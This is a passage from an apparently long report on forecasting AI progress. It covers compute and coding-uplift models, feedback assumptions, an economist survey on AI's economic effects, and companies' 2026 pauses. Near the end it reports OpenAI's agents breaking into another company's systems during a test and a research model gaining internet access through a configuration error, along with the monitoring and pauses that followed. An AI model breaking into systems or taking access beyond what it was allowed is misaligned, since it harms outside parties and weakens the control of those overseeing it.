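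The forecasters therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute the automated coder needs, described in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* of August. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Changing one input at a time gives these waits:

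| Inputs | Months until the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central inputs | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 |

The forecast changes most when the estimate of present uplift changes. A METR trial found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff's estimates were probably too high. The ranges are not equally extreme, so the comparison is rough, but measurement error can clearly dominate a forecast almost two years ahead. It matters more here than for task horizons because, if the trial is right, uplift minus one is still close to zero and would need many doublings to become large.

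Kokotajlo was surprised that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weak support because he chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share one projection of chips, staff and automation. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

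### Simpler and broader models

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and makes no use of task horizons. It projects f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest. If AI finishes its share almost instantly, the same staff complete 1/(1 − f) times as much work, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies their output by 100. Software then improves at the rate

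S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where S is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. As effective compute grows, f rises along a logistic curve. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032.

Kwa's note tests each input by fixing it at one value, drawing the others at random and taking the median date. Two inputs matter much more than the rest. One is β, which ranges from 0.3 to 1. At 0.3, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the next tenfold gain twice as hard, and at 1 it makes it ten times as hard. The other is the growth in effective compute needed to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, which ranges from roughly 4-fold to 67-fold. Raising β alone to 0.9 delays the median only to 2034, and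 raising the compute requirement alone delays it to 2036 only if the requirement exceeds 37-fold. Kwa concludes that dates later than 2036 would generally need both inputs to be high, a joint effect that doesn't show up when only one input is changed at a time.

Kwa uses single values for some important inputs, namely the current rate of software progress (five times a year) and the future growth of staff and computing power. His analysis cannot show how much these matter, although he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The model gives no probability for either exception, though together they cover much of the structural and scenario uncertainty. He also describes most of the inputs as educated guesses and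 says he cannot test the model on earlier years because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of work, which raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. According to the AI Futures Project, the median settings give AGI in 2034. Users can change the settings, including whether workers who lose tasks to AI move to other tasks or leave the workforce for good.

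Unlike the other models, GATE calculates investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of everything people will consume. In the standard version, the planner foresees the future perfectly, an assumption that removes much of the uncertainty about what companies will choose. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much effective compute automation requires, which GATE's developers expect to reduce investment and slow automation. If they are right, scientific uncertainty affects people's choices, and a variance decomposition that treats the two as independent will be inaccurate.

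GATE and Davidson's model both descend from Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, and arrived at a median of 2050 for transformative AI. Davidson kept this approach but also modeled the research that AI would do before reaching that level. His model originally gave AGI in 2040, and with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations stayed the same, so the shift of roughly ten years comes from better parameter values.

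### Algorithms and computing power

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10.

The third factor is the most disputed, and one estimate across many benchmarks puts it at about 6. Using 6 instead of 3 raises the growth of effective compute from 11-fold to 22-fold a year, and after ten years the projections differ by a factor of about a thousand. Prices suggest even faster gains, since the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one estimate and 13 in another. But cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower prices, so these figures overstate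 the contribution of algorithms alone.

Spending matters about as much as this scientific dispute. Going from 3 to 6 adds one doubling of effective compute a year, while ending spending growth would remove 1.3. Slower spending might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. When the AI Futures Project began including computing power for experiments, its median date shifted later by about a year.

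In Kwa's projection, computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029. The yearly factor drops to 2 in 2030 and declines to 1.25 by 2058. His model assumes that algorithms keep improving and that AI takes over more of the work. If instead task horizons doubled a fixed number of times for each doubling of computing power, a doubling time of 4 months at today's growth rate would become 5.5 months when computing power grows by a factor of 2 a year, and 17 months when it grows by a factor of 1.25. In a model of this type that uses OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, task horizons reach one month at 80% reliability seven years later than under simple extrapolation.

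Growth in computing power depends on budgets as well as physics. *GATE* includes limits on energy and chip efficiency, and accounts for how very large amounts of computation would heat the environment. Bengio and colleagues don't expect energy or chip production to stop growth before 2030, so these limits mainly affect longer-term forecasts. A decision to spend less could slow growth much sooner.

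### Whether AI research by AI compounds

The models differ most over what happens once AI does most AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software would then improve at 2 to 32 times its 2020 to 2024 pace, with a median of 8. A year of progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace would take between eleven days and six months.

The second driver is whether the pace of progress then rises or falls. Each improvement makes AI systems better at AI research, but the easiest improvements are found first, so later ones are harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Otherwise, progress slows unless companies add computing power.

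The AI Futures forecasters have changed their minds about whether successive doublings of AI's contribution to research would get faster or slower. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. In the median case of their December 2025 model, each takes 20% longer if only research judgement improves. But the doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old model. Li and colleagues used a published range for the returns to research to estimate a 74% chance of self-sustaining acceleration. Their model and the December 2025 model define the feedback differently, so the probabilities are not strictly comparable, but the gap shows how little the evidence settles even whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

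Evidence from inside the companies does not resolve the question either. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. In Kwa's formula, if AI does half of the research tasks, people complete twice as much work, but progress speeds up only by a factor of 2^α, which is at most 1.27 for the values of α he considers. The formula gives 1.8 only if AI does at least 81% of the tasks, whereas he guessed that the share in January 2026 was between 25% and 50%.

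AI may have taken over many more tasks since January, or the formula may give too little weight to labour. METR's estimate may also be too high, and the lower end of its range, 1.3, would fit the formula. Naam's figures for actual work at OpenAI are another reason for caution, because they show task horizons growing much more slowly than METR's trend implies. Even if AI makes research twice as fast today, later gains may not compound into an explosion if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough.

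### Parameters or structure

The table compares the two kinds of scientific uncertainty. It gives the years until AI reaches the task horizon that automated coding might require, for four possible values of that horizon and three forms of growth. The calculation starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and uses Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months. It leaves out changes in computing power and staff.

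| Form of growth | One month | One year | Three years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Constant doubling time | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 12.0 |

If all twelve combinations are equally likely, the form of growth explains 39% of the variance, the requirement explains 38%, and their interaction explains the other 23%. Raising the requirement from one month to 100 years adds only 14 months to the forecast if doublings get faster, but more than nine years if they get slower. If a forecaster considers only requirements of one year and three years, the form of growth explains 91% of the variance. The shares depend on how much the forecaster already knows about each factor, so neither is the larger source of uncertainty in general.

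For a target n doublings away, changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the date by 3n months. Switching between doublings that shorten by 10% and doublings that lengthen by 10% moves it by

40 × (1.1ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ − 2) months

This becomes the larger effect at about eight doublings, which a steady trend would reach in 33 months. The earlier growth formulas, with a wide range for the rate, give 2.2 years. So the feedback assumption probably becomes the largest scientific uncertainty two to three years ahead, or sooner if a forecaster considers stronger feedback plausible. The published models fit this pattern. In the model behind *AI 2027*, replacing accelerating growth with exponential growth delayed the superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder, by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028. The same kind of change made a five-year difference in Kokotajlo's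 later forecast, which reached further ahead.

The history of the AI Futures model also suggests that structure has mattered more than inputs. The December 2025 version put the superhuman coder five years later than the old version did. New parameter estimates accounted for about one year of the delay, and lower projections of computing power and staff for another. The other three years came from changes in how the model represents research. Two of those three arose because AI contributes less before the milestone in the new model, partly because the old one ignored diminishing returns and partly because it contained a bug. The AI Futures Project says that these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. Kokotajlo thinks that disputes about how to model progress after coding is automated also currently matter more than evidence about the model's inputs.

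Whether an assumption counts as a parameter or as part of a model's structure depends partly on how someone writes the model. The AI Futures model represents the choice between exponential and accelerating growth as a number that users can set, so a Monte Carlo simulation can include it. Kwa and colleagues assumed one form of growth, so their interval contains none of that uncertainty. One model's interval may therefore be wider than another's because the model includes more sources of uncertainty.

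### Allowing for a wrong model

Every run of a simulation uses the same equations, so a model's interval leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Forecasters have to add that chance by judgement. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance that the milestone comes after 2034.

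Lifland has made similar adjustments since the model behind *AI 2027*. That model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he still considered 2030 the better estimate. He now adjusts less because he considers the new model better tested. But the same update corrected two errors that had made forecasts too fast. One was leaving out the time companies need to retrain a model before they can use better algorithms.

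The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of evidence should, on average, reduce uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive, but could easily increase it. If AI progresses more slowly than expected, more of the probability shifts to later years, when computing power and staff also grow more slowly and each remaining step takes longer.

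## What surveys show about the sources of expert disagreement

Survey respondents can weigh things that a model leaves out, but a single growth rate or date doesn't reveal why two respondents disagree. One may expect faster AI progress, while the other expects the economy to respond to it more slowly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of disagreement by asking for an overall forecast and then for forecasts that assume AI reaches a stated level.

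### A survey with three levels of AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They also gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

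- slow progress, in which AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day;
- moderate progress, in which it handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can;
- rapid progress, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, outdoes every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and can run robots in any home or factory.

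AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people can. Respondents knew that the scenarios described what AI would be able to do, and that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use.

On average, economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow AI progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. Although they thought substantial progress was likely, they expected the economy to grow about as fast as it does now. Their median forecast was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with 2.4% over the previous five years. If progress were rapid, they expected growth of 3.3% a year in the first period and 3.5% in the second, while AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%.

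In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI with electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and limits on energy, chips and data centre construction.

### How the decomposition works

The study applies the law of total variance twice, first to separate the scenarios and then the forecasters. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast economic growth. Within any scenario, each forecast has a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is a variance of 1.

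In the first case, Anna and Ben agree about the effects of rapid AI progress. Both expect growth of 2% without it and 6% with it, but Anna gives it a 10% chance and Ben gives it 50%. In the second case, both give it a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but Anna expects 4% growth with it and Ben expects 8%.

| Part of the variance | Same effects, different odds | Same odds, different effects |
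|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 1.00 (23%) | 1.00 (18%) |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 1.20 (22%) |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 2.72 (62%) | 3.36 (60%) |
| Disagreement about the odds of the scenarios | 0.64 (15%) | 0 |

In the first case, Anna's overall expectation is 2.4% and Ben's is 4.0%. Each is 0.8 points from the midpoint, which gives a variance of 0.64 (0.8²). In the second case, their forecasts for the rapid scenario are each 2 points from 6%, which gives a variance of 4. Multiplying this by the scenario's 30% chance gives 1.2. The bottom two rows add up to 3.36 in both cases, because on average rapid progress has a 30% chance and adds four points to growth (0.3 × 0.7 × 4²).

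### What the economists disagreed about

In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, 78.7% of the variance came from each economist's uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 16.1% came from disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario. Only 5.1% came from differences between scenarios, nearly all of it because individual economists were unsure which scenario would occur. Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities contributed 0.3% of the total variance.

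The table gives the economists' results for all five outcomes that the study decomposed.

| Outcome | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.7% |
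| Unemployment, 2030 | 81.0% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 73.7% | 25.3% | 1.0% |
| Median household income, 2030 | 92.8% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Median household income, 2050 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable AI will become. Learning how fast AI will progress could make the economy harder to predict. The economists' combined forecast for growth to 2030 has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. This would fall to 1.4 if they knew that AI progress would not be rapid, but rise to 2.0 if they knew that it would be.

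### How the range widens for work

The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expects 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or 55.0% in 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid.

The ranges around these medians are wide. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions, the middle 80% for participation in 2030 ran from 56.9% to 65.2%. In the rapid scenario, it ran from 53.1% to 64.4% for 2030 and from 44.8% to 64.7% for 2050. The last range is about 20 percentage points wide, compared with eight for the first. Its lower end would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce, while its upper end would put participation above today's level, even though AI had surpassed people at most tasks two decades earlier.

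Disagreement grows faster than individual uncertainty as the forecast horizon lengthens. Multiplying the economists' shares by their total variance shows that disagreement within scenarios rises about tenfold between 2030 and 2050, while individual uncertainty only doubles. Among AI experts, disagreement becomes the larger part of the variance for 2050, at 61.7% compared with 34.0% for individual uncertainty.

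The slow growth of individual uncertainty is a little suspicious. Measured from the time of the survey, 2050 is about six times as far away as 2030, so under a random walk with a known trend, the variance would be about six times as large for 2050 as for 2030. Participation usually changes slowly, which could justify a smaller increase, but many economists may also have made their ranges for 2050 too narrow.

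Respondents also estimated the effects of six policies. The median economist thought that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower labor force participation in 2030 by two percentage points, and that a federal job guarantee would raise it by one to two. The gap between these policies, three to four points, is larger than the 2.2-point gap between slow and rapid AI progress. But economists gave each policy less than a 1% chance of adoption by the end of 2026, so the choice between them adds almost nothing to the variance. Several respondents thought that rapid progress would eventually make such policies more likely. If so, science and human choices are not independent sources of uncertainty.

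### The case that capability comes first

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ far more than the economists' survey answers do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range at 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year over the next decade, a difference of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. The economist Tom Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, attributes this spread mainly to different assumptions about AI's capabilities rather than to disagreement about economics.

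Cunningham (2025) collected 14 forecasts of the extra economic growth from AI in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Twelve put it at 2.8 percentage points a year or less. The other two put it at 18 and 30 points, and both assume that machines will do all work within about 20 years. The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast, at the low end, is 0.07 points a year. Cunningham noted in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that this forecast effectively assumes AI will not improve.

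Economic assumptions still matter a great deal among the low forecasts. Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their labour costs by 27% on average. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also based their forecast on existing AI and used the same kind of formula, but they interpreted the evidence on its inputs differently and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. The size of this disagreement depends on the scale. As a ratio, it is 3.3 doublings, more than half the 5.5 doublings between 0.68 and 30. The difference in percentage points is tiny and would add little to a variance measured in points.

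Cunningham compares models, while Karger and colleagues compare people's beliefs. A model's output is a conditional forecast, and the people who built the model may not expect it to come true. For example, the 30% forecast comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Assumptions about capability can therefore explain most of the difference between published forecasts even if they explain little of the disagreement among economists.

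The two findings are also hard to compare because they involve different degrees of automation. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, whereas in the models with explosive growth, machines do all of them. If people remain necessary for even a few essential tasks, those tasks can limit growth across the whole economy. The difference in automation may therefore explain some of the gap between the economists' 3.5% and a model's 18%.

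Respondents may also have taken the rapid scenario less literally than its wording requires. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without seriously asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can, and he now thinks the result would be drastic. Even after rapid progress, the economists in the survey expected white-collar jobs to make up about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, roughly today's share, and unemployment to be 6%. Slow diffusion could explain these answers, but so could a reluctance to imagine a very different economy.

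### How much depends on the survey's design

The scenarios explain little of the variance because economists expect similar economic outcomes from them. On average, they expect rapid progress to raise growth to 2030 by about one percentage point. Because they give rapid progress an average probability of 14%, a one-point effect can produce at most about 5% of the variance, however much they disagree about the odds. If 14% of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it would not happen, disagreement about capability would have accounted for the whole 5.1%, still less than a third of the share for disagreement within scenarios. Rapid progress would have to add about four points to growth for the scenarios to explain half the variance.

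#### Where the scenarios begin and end

The decomposition has two categories because respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecasts and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress and inferred the range for the pair, so the difference between slow and moderate progress counts as variation within a scenario. The median economist expects growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Based on these figures and the average probabilities, separating all three scenarios would raise their share from about 5% to 8.5%, which is noticeable but doesn't change the conclusion.

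The study also dropped answers from which it could not infer the missing range. In these cases, a person's overall range was too narrow to be consistent with their range for rapid progress, so the calculated variance was negative. This happened with 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 16% for 2050, but with about 40% of the public's, so the results for the public deserve less weight.

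People can also interpret the same scenario differently. Each scenario combined research, coding, creative work and robotics, so two economists who both assumed rapid progress may have pictured AI with different abilities. The study counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small because the written explanations were fairly consistent in how they departed from the scenarios. People who departed from them usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

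Extreme outcomes are a more serious problem. The study capped growth at 10% a year so that a few answers would not dominate the variance, although some AI experts forecast much more. Respondents also gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so they could not express a small chance of explosive growth. A forecast with a 2% chance of 30% growth and 2.5% growth otherwise has a variance of almost 15, while the total variance in economists' forecasts for 2030 is 2.2. The decomposition therefore describes disagreement about fairly normal futures, and small probabilities of extreme growth could change it completely.

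#### Fixing capability only to 2030

The dates create a problem at both lead times. The forecast for 2030 covers average growth from 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. Even rapid progress would have little time to affect that average, so the dates almost guarantee a small effect.

By the late 2040s, AI will have had plenty of time to affect the economy, but the scenarios, which describe progress to 2030, no longer determine what AI can do. Two people who both expect slow progress to 2030 may disagree about whether machines will do nearly all work by 2045. The study would record their different forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects, even though they differ over what AI will be able to do. This could explain much of the disagreement over participation in 2050. Of its 39.7 percentage points, 32.2 arise when progress to 2030 is slow or moderate.

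Disagreement within a scenario may not be about AI, since economists also differ over immigration, ageing and trade. About two-thirds of their disagreement over growth to 2030 arises in the slow and moderate scenarios. If that disagreement reflects only these ordinary matters, and would be just as large under rapid progress, then ordinary disagreement accounts for about 12 of the 16.1 percentage points. The effects of AI would account for the other four, which is still far more than the 0.3 points from disagreement over the odds of the scenarios, but much less than the 16.1 on which the study bases its conclusion.

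#### Asking economists

The pattern holds for every group surveyed, not just economists. Differences between scenarios explain at most 7% of the variance for any group or outcome, and disagreement within scenarios always exceeds disagreement about the scenarios' odds. In AI experts' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 14.3% of the variance and disagreement about the odds for 0.5%, although these experts might have been expected to care more about capability.

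A second sample gave a similar result. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described earlier, answered a shorter version of the questions. Its economists gave rapid AI progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but they did not expect faster economic growth. The median forecast for overall growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both groups, and the panel's forecast for the rapid scenario was slightly lower, at 3.0% compared with 3.3%.

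Neither sample necessarily represents the people with the strongest views. About 3% of the experts invited to the main survey completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known figures. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and Karger and colleagues partly corrected for this by weighting the responses. Their survey also displayed historical data prominently, which they suggest may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

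The study gives good evidence that most respondents expect modest economic effects even from very capable AI, but it does not show that capability matters little to the economy. To show that, a survey would need to specify what AI can do at the date of the economic outcome and allow some time for people to use it.

### When the question changes the answer

In surveys about capability itself, small changes in wording can move the answer by decades. The clearest case is the 69-year gap, mentioned earlier, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

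Both survey questions were about what machines could do, not whether they would be deployed. One asked when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and the other asked when all occupations would become fully *automatable*. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, or come close. The 69-year gap between the answers is therefore very hard to explain as a belief about technology.

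People may consider responsibility, trust and coordination when they think about an occupation but overlook them when they think about separate tasks. If so, respondents picture the same event differently depending on which question they answer. Answers about occupations were also less stable. Their median was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, compared with a shift of 13 years for tasks, but it was still far later than the median for tasks. Averaging the answers to the two questions would give a date that almost no respondent meant.

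Experts' forecasts for the same event depend on how the question is framed. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. Answers to the second form tend to imply later dates, by roughly 10 to 15 years. That difference is about half of the 24-year wait implied by the 2023 median, and similar to the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Comparing two surveys that framed the question differently could therefore make it look as if experts had changed their minds when they had not.

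A forecast date can also depend on a condition that readers overlook. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel had to agree that it did.

Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who shared that view and the median date of 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, so their overall 50% date would be later. A headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 omits both the definition of AGI and this condition.

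Careful wording would remove most of this spread, but a precise question may cover less than people want to know. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked about a famous open mathematics problem. The question was clear enough to reveal what looks like a large error, but solving such a problem would not show that AI can do most people's jobs.

### Why agreement is not certainty

Expert forecasts can agree closely even when the outcome is hard to predict. Karger and colleagues compared their survey results with nine published forecasts of US growth for 2025–2029, from government agencies, international organisations and companies. Eight of the nine lay between 1.9% and 2.1%. The median economist in the survey gave an 80% range of 1.0% to 4.0% for the same period, which is 15 times as wide as the range of those eight forecasts.

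The spread of the survey's central forecasts also understates the economists' uncertainty. Half of the economists gave a central forecast for growth to 2030 between 2.0% and 3.0%. The middle half of their pooled distribution, which includes each person's own uncertainty, runs from 1.6% to 3.4%, a range nearly twice as wide.

Even the pooled distribution describes only what respondents believe, and they could all be wrong in the same direction, since they saw the same historical charts and had read much of the same research. The scored forecasts of benchmarks and company revenue contained shared errors of this kind, which a survey of the same forecasters at the time would not have revealed. Disagreement can also exaggerate uncertainty, as when two confident researchers give different forecasts because they understand "full automation" differently.

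Averaging can also hide disagreement. Cunningham observes that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect rapid progress in AI but smooth, nearly flat economic trends. Such a trend might mean that everyone expects little change. It could also come from combining the forecasts of people who expect drastic change soon, much later or never, which would smooth out any sudden break. A planner would need to prepare very differently in the two cases.

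Karger and colleagues cite research showing that a pooled forecast can be poorly calibrated even if each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time. They pooled the forecasts to study disagreement, which the pooled distribution preserves. For the forecasts themselves, they prefer to take the median of each percentile across respondents. With that method, economists' 80% range for economic growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress is 1.0% to 7.0%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The upper end is 8.4% in the pooled distribution.

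## What companies' and governments' decisions have changed so far

Most models of AI progress hold human decisions fixed, and the economists surveyed gave each policy on their list less than a 1% chance of adoption by the end of 2026. Neither the models nor the survey can show how much choices matter in practice. Decisions made in 2026 provide some direct evidence for forecasts weeks and months ahead, where choices are expected to play almost no role.

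### What companies held back

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. It stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold without giving an end date. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

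The release of GPT-6 Astra was delayed for a related reason. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The original release date was never public, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. OpenAI at first limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

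Later in September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* covers the year's events up to the end of November and lists no later release.

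Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, said the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, with the start of pretraining for its next model moved from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The training delay was still in effect in early December, and Anthropic will extend it if its security is not good enough by January (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)).

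### How much progress the delays cost

The table converts each delay into doublings of the task horizon, assuming all progress stopped for that long. The last two rows are proposals. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

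| Delay | Length | Doublings, at 4 months each | Doublings, at 3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September training pause | 11 days | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 6 | 4 to 8 |

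The company pauses probably delayed progress by less than their full length, because other work continued. Anthropic, for example, is still doing smaller-scale research, which should make up part of the lost time. Even a full two-week delay from OpenAI's pause would be too small to detect on a chart of task horizons, since it equals only about a fifth of the standard deviation of METR's estimate for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5.

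Some measures introduced during a pause keep using computing power after it ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use it monitors. If that applied to all of a company's computing, the same chips would do a sixth less work. With effective compute growing about 11-fold a year, this would cause a one-time delay of about four weeks. The actual delay is smaller because the monitoring covers only some of the work. The July investigation was cheaper. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put its computing cost at $4 million to $15 million, at most 3% of the cost of one of the largest training runs.

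Anthropic has also adopted a shorter version of the proposed waiting period. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. At present this delays research very little. If the previous model makes research 1.8 times as fast and the new one makes it twice as fast, 14 days of work with the previous model achieve as much as 12.6 days with the new one, a delay of 1.4 days.

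The rule would matter much more if AI began producing its own successors within days. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 60- to 90-day wait allows four to six. In the model of an intelligence explosion described earlier, a fixed deployment delay was enough to stop capability from becoming infinite. A waiting period can therefore change the shape of growth as well as its speed, so it is hard to classify as either scenario or structural uncertainty. So far the rule binds one company, exempts safety and security research, and lets Anthropic decide which research qualifies, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

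### Existence, release and measurement

A forecast about "the best AI system" may be about what exists inside a laboratory, what the public can use, or what outsiders can measure, and one decision can affect these very differently.

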